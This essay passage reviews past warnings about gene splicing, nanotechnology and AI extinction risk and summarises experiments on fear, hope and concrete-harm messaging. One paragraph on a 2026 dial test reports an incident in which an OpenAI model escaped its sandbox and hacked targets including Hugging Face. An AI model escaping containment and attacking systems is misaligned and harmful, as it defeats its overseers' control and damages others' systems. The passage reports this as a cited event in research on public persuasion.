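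The council stopped the more dangerous experiments for three months, and later extended the halt. It also appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists, including a nurse, a nun and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Krimsky was also a member. The board questioned experts on both sides for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, and the council made this local law in February.

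SIAI's supporters had feared that an alarmed public would ban a technology or attack the people developing it. In Cambridge, the mayor encouraged the alarm, but residents with no training in biology reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. Unlike most voters, they had time, access to both sides and a particular laboratory to decide about. Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres, so the local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

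Congress also considered laws on gene splicing in 1977 but passed none. Berg thinks interest in a ban faded once people saw that the technology could make money. This suggests that advocates of restrictions do better before an industry exists, though the evidence of danger was also weakening by 1977.

### Drexler, Joy and the grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler presented nanotechnology to the public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. He imagined assemblers, molecular machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in the right places. Most of the book is hopeful, but one chapter warns of what he called "grey goo", tiny replicators that escape and turn the living world into more replicators. If one machine copied itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, the number would double 36 times in ten hours and reach 68 billion.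 In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material.

Drexler wrote for general readers and technology enthusiasts, and he did not ask them to stop the research. He thought somebody would build assemblers anyway, so responsible countries should build them first and prepare defences. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan for AI followed the same reasoning. For years, the people who knew about grey goo were mainly those who already liked the rest of his book.

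Bill Joy's *Wired* essay of April 2000, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, brought warnings about self-replicating technology to a much larger audience. Joy had written software that much of the industry used, so readers could not easily take him for an enemy of technology. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. A bomb needs rare materials and large factories, but a small group with the right knowledge might release something that copies itself. He discussed the failure to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1946 and feared that scientists were about to repeat it. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous research and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

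The essay provoked a long public argument, but no government or company gave up any of the technologies Joy had named. President Clinton had announced a large federal nanotechnology programme that January, and it continued to grow. Joy had not said which experiments should stop, who would stop them or how anyone would check, so even a laboratory director who fully agreed with him would not have known what to do.

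In late 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny machines that kills people. In early 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. Most researchers who called their work nanotechnology were making very small particles, coatings and electronic parts that could not copy themselves. They had watched European consumers reject genetically modified food, and they feared that the public would reject their work too because of self-copying machines that none of them was building.

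### The quarrel with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but he came to think Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine handling single atoms would need several "fingers" in a space too small for them, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

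Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He wrote that living cells already build complicated structures with molecular machines, and that artificial machines could guide reactive molecules into place without picking up every atom. Smalley replied that the machinery of cells depends on water and cannot make steel or computer chips, while chemistry without water would need something that Drexler had not described. Neither persuaded the other. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children", and promised that the self-replicating robot Drexler imagined would never exist.

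The children's fear was not evidence that Smalley was right about the chemistry, though if the machine could not exist, he had a good reason to reassure people. His complaint does show how the warning had harmed Drexler, because a leading scientist in the field Drexler had made famous now wanted other chemists to help undo his influence.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of the kind of molecular manufacturing Drexler proposed. The final law called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Drexler's supporters blamed researchers and businesses that did not want to be associated with grey goo. They may have been right, but many chemists also agreed with Smalley about the science,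 and would have had little interest in Drexler's machines even if he had never frightened anybody.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming replicators and could instead be a fixed machine, like a printer, that depends on special supplies and cannot escape. They thought the kind of accident Drexler had described in 1986 was very unlikely, because a replicator that could survive on its own would be difficult and pointless to build. They still thought someone might build one on purpose, but worried more about an arms race with new weapons. Drexler told reporters that he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo".

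He had kept most of his argument but withdrawn its best-known part. That July, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw no sign of self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and recommended research into whether tiny particles were poisonous. Since then, governments have mostly focused on whether the particles are poisonous.

### Which lessons survive a comparison

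People draw several rules from these episodes, such as "warners should speak quietly to insiders", "they should avoid frightening people", or "they should ask for something small". Each rule can be compared with what happened.

| Episode | Audience | Fear | Request | Did they get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | Officials | Moderate | A demonstration, then a treaty | No |
| Atomic scientists, 1945–47 | General public | High | International control | No |
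| Campaign against tests, 1954–63 | General public | High | An end to tests | Yes, above ground |
| Berg letter, 1974 | Other biologists | Low | A pause in two kinds of experiment | Yes |
| Opponents in Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council | High | No risky gene splicing | For some months |
| Joy's essay, 2000 | Readers of *Wired* | High | An end to whole lines of research | No |

Quiet warnings to insiders succeeded in 1974, when Berg's readers could carry out his request simply by not doing an experiment, but failed in 1945, when the Chicago scientists could only ask the people in charge. Very frightening campaigns failed twice, succeeded once and won a temporary halt in Cambridge, so fear alone does not explain the results either.

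Limited requests have done better than sweeping ones. The three requests that failed were for a treaty to control the bomb or an end to whole fields of research, and the successful ones were narrower. But the Franck committee's immediate request was only for a demonstration, and the government refused even though it could easily have arranged one. Small requests may also succeed because they change little. Hundreds of underground nuclear tests followed the treaty of 1963, for example.

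### How AI differs

Grace chose to study Asilomar partly because work on AI risk looked unpromising to outsiders. She and Alexander Berger of GiveWell listed the reasons, including that the danger was unfamiliar, hard to predict and many years away, that few respected scientists were worried, and that there would be few chances to learn from mistakes. The Asilomar biologists had also acted on an unfamiliar danger with little room for error, but many leading scientists shared their concern, and the experiments in question could already be done. Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar had prepared for a risk fifteen years away.

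These differences have narrowed since 2015. Prominent AI researchers now warn about extinction, and few people think very powerful machines are far off. Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that in March 2023 many of these researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading AI companies paused, although the biologists had kept such a pause for months.

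The obvious reason is money. In 1974 gene splicing had hardly any commercial value, and one agency paid for most of the work. Competing companies now spend billions of dollars on AI, and some have organised against rules they dislike. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that competition and commerce would make an agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today, even in biology. Gene-splicing companies followed the NIH rules, but those rules let them keep making their products, whereas a company asked to stop building more capable AI would have to give up the product.

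Advocates who warn of extinction from AI also have no disaster like Hiroshima to point to. The atomic scientists could show photographs of the destroyed city, and still failed to get international control of nuclear weapons. AI advocates cannot wait for an example, because the disaster they fear would leave nobody to learn from it. A smaller accident might help them, but it might also persuade a government to build stronger AI for its own protection, as the first Soviet atomic test helped persuade Truman to approve development of the hydrogen bomb.

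Many of those who now warn about AI also build it. Szilard and Berg had likewise worked on the technologies they warned about, which gave them authority. Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after its managers overruled engineers who had worked on its seals and warned against launching in the cold. Those engineers gained nothing by speaking up, but when the head of an AI company warns about AI, listeners may suspect an advertisement for how powerful its products are. Price quotes an editorial in *Nature* that made this accusation. Berg avoided such suspicion by stopping his own experiment before he asked others to stop theirs, a sacrifice that a company has not made if it warns about AI and keeps building it.

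### What three cases can support

These three cases are a small, non-random sample. People remember Szilard because there was a bomb, and Asilomar because its organisers wrote about it for decades. They have mostly forgotten the warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing, as well as the quiet ones that worked. Anyone who studies only famous warnings will tend to exaggerate how much warnings matter.

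The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that somewhat resembled AI, including Szilard's campaign for secrecy and Asilomar. Action seemed more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government looked ready to step in, and journals and respected scientists gave their support. The list is sensible, but five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. AI Impacts, a research project that looks for past efforts similar to early work on AI risk, counts Szilard's 1934 patent among the better matches. MIRI concluded that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

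Grace wrote that Asilomar added only one data point to questions such as how well social pressure enforces a burdensome rule, though one is worth having when there are so few. The biologists' example shows that scientists can stop promising work because of a danger they have not seen, and the treaty of 1963 shows that frightening the public does not always backfire. But the cases do not show how likely either would be to happen again with AI.

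## Experiments on fear, hope and concrete harms

Researchers can test the effect of a frightening message by giving it to randomly chosen people, giving others a hopeful message or none, and comparing the groups. No such comparison is possible for the 1946 campaign, so nobody can tell whether a calmer one would have made Americans more supportive of a treaty. Psychologists have tested health warnings in such experiments since the 1950s and climate warnings more recently. Since 2023, several teams have tested warnings about AI.

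### How a fear appeal works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. The most widely used account of how fear appeals work is communication researcher Kim Witte's extended parallel process model. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, the model holds that people judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. They also judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed action would work and whether they can help bring it about. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, they then either control the danger by doing what the message recommends or control the fear by resisting the message.

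A smoker who expects cigarettes to kill him and thinks he could quit has a good reason to try. If he is just as frightened but sure he would fail, he can feel better by deciding that doctors exaggerate.

A warning of extinction from AI describes the most severe threat possible but gives the listener little to do about it. To feel effective, a voter has to believe that a law would work, that other countries would pass one too, and that one more letter to a politician would make a difference. The model therefore predicts that advocates who explain the danger well but the remedy badly will produce denial. The British politician who told ControlAI about going home "very aware" with nothing to do was halfway to denial.

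Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Witte and Allen found that fear appeals can make a threat seem more severe and change behaviour, at least when people believe they can protect themselves. In a larger analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which means the average person who received the warning scored higher than about 61 per cent of those who did not. Fear also seems to work better when the message asks people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when it asks them to keep doing something. If the same holds for AI, fear would be better at getting people to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

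These averages hide some failures. In one vaccination study, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. There is also much less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

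Researchers and the institutions that use their findings have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

### Dire warnings about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than smoking is, because one person's actions hardly affect the outcome. *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Feinberg and Willer, is the study people cite most often against frightening messages. It argues that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News that warming will ruin innocent lives threatens this belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the warming isn't real.

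In their two experiments, a dire message increased scepticism about climate change among people with a strong belief in a just world, but reduced it if the message included a solution. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than "fear backfires". The Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire* quotes the researchers' conclusion that fear can undermine a message "especially when not coupled with a clear solution".

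Even this is uncertain. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, said the original studies were too small to give a reliable answer and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. Feinberg also worked on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which retested three highly cited ways of talking about climate change on 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that they persuade. The project then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects.

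An encouraging result about fear has also failed to replicate. A 2018 study found that a threatening message about the climate made people see more risk and feel more willing to take part in activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated the study with the same materials and a similar sample but did not reproduce the main effects, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*. The climate research therefore does not settle whether advocates should frighten people.

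Research on climate messages shows how little a short message usually changes. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested statements about what scientists agree on with 10,527 participants. Stating the consensus corrected many people's idea of what scientists think, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened their own belief in climate change by at most 0.10 and had no direct effect on their support for public action. Adding that scientists consider the situation a crisis made no further difference.

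### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of the AI warnings often say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Price quotes the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects other versions of this criticism. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and David Thorstad argues that companies use it to appear careful while escaping pressure to fix present problems.

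In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

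The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 readers in 100 moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. The evidence of an effect was weaker on a ten-point scale.

The experiments gave mixed results on present harms. In the first, the extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looks like distraction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had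 no effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed significance. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that readers can worry about only one thing at a time. The researchers were not partial to the advocates. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes announced the result on social media with a reference to "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

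The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments cannot settle the argument about institutions. A reader can worry about one harm without worrying less about another, but a minister with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Members of the public also think about priorities when asked to. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36 per cent of those who rejected the 2023 sentence on extinction said other problems mattered more. Researchers would have to trace grants, newspaper space and parliamentary time to find out whether the warnings have drawn money or attention away from work on present harms.

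### How much one text changes people's minds

Hoes and Gilardi found a small effect. Other researchers report effects that range from very small to very large, and much of the difference comes from how they asked their questions.

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. They spent about three minutes reading, and 79 per cent then said the text had made them more concerned. The four texts did not differ significantly in their effects. Wilson concluded that short explanations work very well, but he had no control group, and 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. He also asked people directly how the text had affected them, which encourages polite answers.

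Arguments about AI risk seem less persuasive when people are asked for a numerical estimate before and after reading them. Katja Grace, who had written MIRI's study of Asilomar, and Nathan Young did this in what AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls "a small and scrappy poll". Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent.

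In an earlier round, the researchers had printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The group was small, but the result should worry anyone who plans a campaign from experiments in which the audience hears one side, because in a real campaign opponents supply the counterarguments.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates constantly use it in public. A commenter suggested that this was because the text said experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5 per cent, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24 per cent, so those who deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimates.

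A longer text can shift opinion further. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no effect. For comparison, they had 97 of their 815 American participants read excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. These readers then had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' beliefs about people losing control of AI, which are the beliefs advocates most want to change. A frightening text may therefore turn people against AI without convincing them of that risk.

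Hou and colleagues, whose funders included the US National Science Foundation, compared these answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The questions about testing and control were different before and after, which may explain part of the change. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, and it produced the strongest result.

### Fear compared with hope

Yudkowsky advised writers in 1999 to let readers feel the hope before the risk. The nearest thing to a test of that advice is a master's dissertation at Oxford by Johanna, who posted a summary on the EA Forum. The study randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One version focused only on the danger, another emphasised promising work to reduce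 it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Among those who read the frightening article, 9 per cent gave the highest rating, "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The article would probably have raised estimates more if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

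The articles ranked differently on different questions. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, which fits the theory that efficacy matters as well as threat. The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development, while feeling hopeful made people less likely to support one. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more willing to read about or discuss the subject.

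If these results hold, an advocate who wants a regulator can sound hopeful without losing support, but one who wants development to stop probably cannot. However, the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The author also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A grant from Lightspeed Grants paid for the participants.

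### Jobs, children and people with names

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so typically saw each message three or four times.

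Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did almost equally well, which suggests the subject mattered more than the wording.

The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast anything that keeps doubling will grow, and pay most attention to what affects their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they borrowed them from other fields and have not tested them on AI.

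A forced choice also shows only which message people prefer. If a message about jobs would lead 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would lead 10, extinction could finish last with only two fewer signatures. It could also finish last if it drove people away, and the survey can't distinguish the two cases because it had no control group. How compelling people find an argument may not be a good guide to its effect either. Grace and Young included a dummy argument in their poll, that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of danger.

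The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it, so they had no reason to want the extinction theme to do poorly.

Concrete messages can also be about large dangers. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, a deepfake or a chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the story of one person raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid. The most compelling story was about a fictional victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. A writer can likewise describe what extinction would do to one imaginary person, even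 though it has had no real victims. Readers may, however, remember the person and miss the reasoning, as many did with Skynet.

A real event may work better than either. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and finally to proposed laws. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script backed up the part about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

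For August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. They also started mentioning *Terminator* and *2001*, partly because the firm admitted in the new script that the subject sounded like Hollywood. The early advocates had tried hard to avoid that comparison, but it seems to have done no damage here.

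The firm changed several parts of the script at once, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. The firm still had one useful finding in July, that participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation" in general.

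### Newcomers and experts

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, for about 35, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

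The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change. Participants chose from ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range as before. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93 per cent, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96 per cent.

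People who had heard less about the subject were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Experts may know the weaknesses in the argument, but two people are too few to show it. These two may just have heard the argument before. The newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The title page shows that the speaker helped write the study, which is a conflict of interest.

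Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had tried something similar on 111 people with training or experience in AI. Each read one of four texts: Bill Joy's *Wired* essay from 2000; a vivid forecast by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner; a calmer excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; or an ordinary news story about AI safety that did not mention extinction. None of the texts measurably changed opinions. Participants liked Russell's best. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared Aschenbrenner's forecast to Ray Kurzweil's.

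Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. About one in ten of the people he emailed had replied, and a fellowship for AI safety research paid for the work. He also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. He suspects that they would worry more if they learned more, but people who are already worried may simply read more about safety. His experiment gives little evidence that reading a single text would make these experts worry more.

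### Why the results seem to conflict

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines work, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is the worst theme available. Both can be right, because the best article to send depends on whether a researcher measures belief or action. Suppose a campaign sends an article about extinction to 1,000 people and an article about jobs to another 1,000. The first raises the number who think AI could end humanity from 300 to 400, and the number who write to a politician from five to eight. The second changes nobody's mind about extinction but produces 15 letters.

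A message can change someone's belief, worry, support for a policy or willingness to act without changing the other three. Fear in particular does not always lead to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the view that the direct effects of emotion are "more mental than behavioral". Most of the AI studies measure only what people say they think or would do. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their measures, but their article focuses on the ratings.

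Letters also differ in what they ask for. Fifteen letters about jobs may win grants for retraining, which would not slow the race to superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that could also guard against larger dangers. They admit the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. For MIRI, eight letters asking for an international halt could be more useful than 15 asking for something else.

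The studies are also limited because they measured reactions within minutes or hours, with no follow-up of the same people weeks later. If half of an effect faded every week, a rise of 0.28 points would fall to 0.035 after three weeks. Repetition might instead strengthen the effect, or tire the audience. A single reading is a poor model of a campaign, in which people hear the same claim for years from speakers they like and dislike.

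### Hostility to the messenger

The early advocates feared that people would turn against them, but none of these AI studies measured that. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI, but none were about the people giving the warning. The Oxford study measured whether participants found the article credible, but not whether they resented its author.

In 1953, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to frightening messages, as *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts. Some people stop paying attention, some forget or play down the threat, and some become aggressive towards whoever delivered the message.

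In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, a study published in July 2026, researchers taught people to recognise manipulative "doom" headlines about the climate, then showed them a simulated social media feed. The training made people dislike and flag such headlines more often and share them slightly less. People who found doom headlines more manipulative also had weaker intentions to help the environment, though this link does not prove that the headlines weakened those intentions. Opponents of AI warnings could use the same training to make people suspicious of the warnings before they hear them.

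Multifoliaterose argued in 2010 that an unconvincing advocate can leave listeners less receptive than before. That argument is therefore still untested. An average can hide listeners who became less receptive. The 15 per cent who lowered their estimates in Grace and Young's poll might be among them, or might just have forgotten their first answer.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the same speaker give a frightening talk, a hopeful one or a talk on another subject. Afterwards they could offer everyone five dollars to keep or to donate to either the speaker's organisation or a group that opposes it. A month later they could ask whether each person would listen to a different speaker on the same subject.

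## The decision to state the risk of extinction plainly

Advocates began to talk openly about extinction in the spring of 2023, before most of the experiments on AI warnings had been run. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, so millions of people had now talked with an AI. Reporters wanted to know what the worried experts thought, and the experts had to decide how much to tell them.

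### The *Time* essay

On 29 March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. In an essay TIME published the same day, Yudkowsky said he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if somebody built an AI much smarter than people under conditions like the present ones, everyone on Earth would die, and he called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He repeated the argument that nobody knew how to make such an AI care about people. He added that the AI would not stay inside computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. He guessed that solving the problem could take at least 30 years.

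He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU (the chips used to train AI) and cap the computing power anyone could use, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

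Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years, though in 1999 it was the reaction he had most wanted to avoid. He also quoted an email from his partner about her daughter's first lost tooth, and wrote that people who grieve because a child may not grow up are past "playing political chess". In this he followed his own earlier advice to writers, which was to appeal only to feelings they themselves act on.

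The essay attracted attention immediately. One commenter on the EA Forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that the essay had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to striking other countries, including nuclear powers. Elsewhere, critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes.

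He answered in two notes over the next two days. He wrote that every law rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail, and that he had openly stated what his plan would require so that opponents could argue it was too much. He distinguished lawful force under a treaty from a private attack. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, not that they should use nuclear weapons first, and he cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

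His distinction between a treaty and an attack is sound. But he ignored his own 1999 warning that readers repeat only the highlights, and readers repeated the line about airstrikes. "Enforce the ban, by force if necessary" would have been harder to quote against him, though it would also have hidden some of the dangers of enforcement, which he wanted readers to see.

A deeper problem was that the essay's policy depended on a high probability of extinction, which Yudkowsky could assert in a magazine but had no room to defend. As a reader pointed out in LessWrong's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, nearly everyone will think the proposals deranged if the risk is about 1 per cent, and nearly everyone will support something like them if it is above 50 per cent.

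### A sentence that company heads could sign

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among them. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds Dario Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta".

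The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* reports that they kept the statement short so that it would stand out while everyone was discussing different parts of the problem. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told Australia's ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

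Keeping the statement short also kept signers who would have objected to a longer version. Suppose 350 people would sign the bare sentence, and the organisers then added a probability, a date, an explanation of how AI would kill people, and a remedy. If each addition lost two in five of the remaining signers, about 45 would be left.

| | *Time* essay | One-sentence statement |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction? | The most likely result | Not stated |
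| What should governments do? | Ban large training runs everywhere, by force if necessary | Give the risk priority |
| What else is missing? | How inspectors would check the ban | How, when and through whose fault it could happen |
| Who could sign? | People who accept a ban and its costs | Anyone who takes the risk seriously, including people building AI |
| What followed? | A White House question and accusations of violence | Headlines worldwide, and complaints about distraction from present harms |

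The statement was much better than the essay at showing that worry about extinction was respectable. An official could dismiss Yudkowsky as one eccentric, but not Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories together. But the statement was useless as a guide to action, because people who put the risk at 1 per cent or at 99 per cent could all sign it, and the company heads signed and went on building AI. The essay set out exactly what officials should do, but they would have had few respectable allies in doing it.

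Neither text kept the public's attention for long. The introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast with Nate Soares, says that people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "moved on".

### MIRI's case for bluntness

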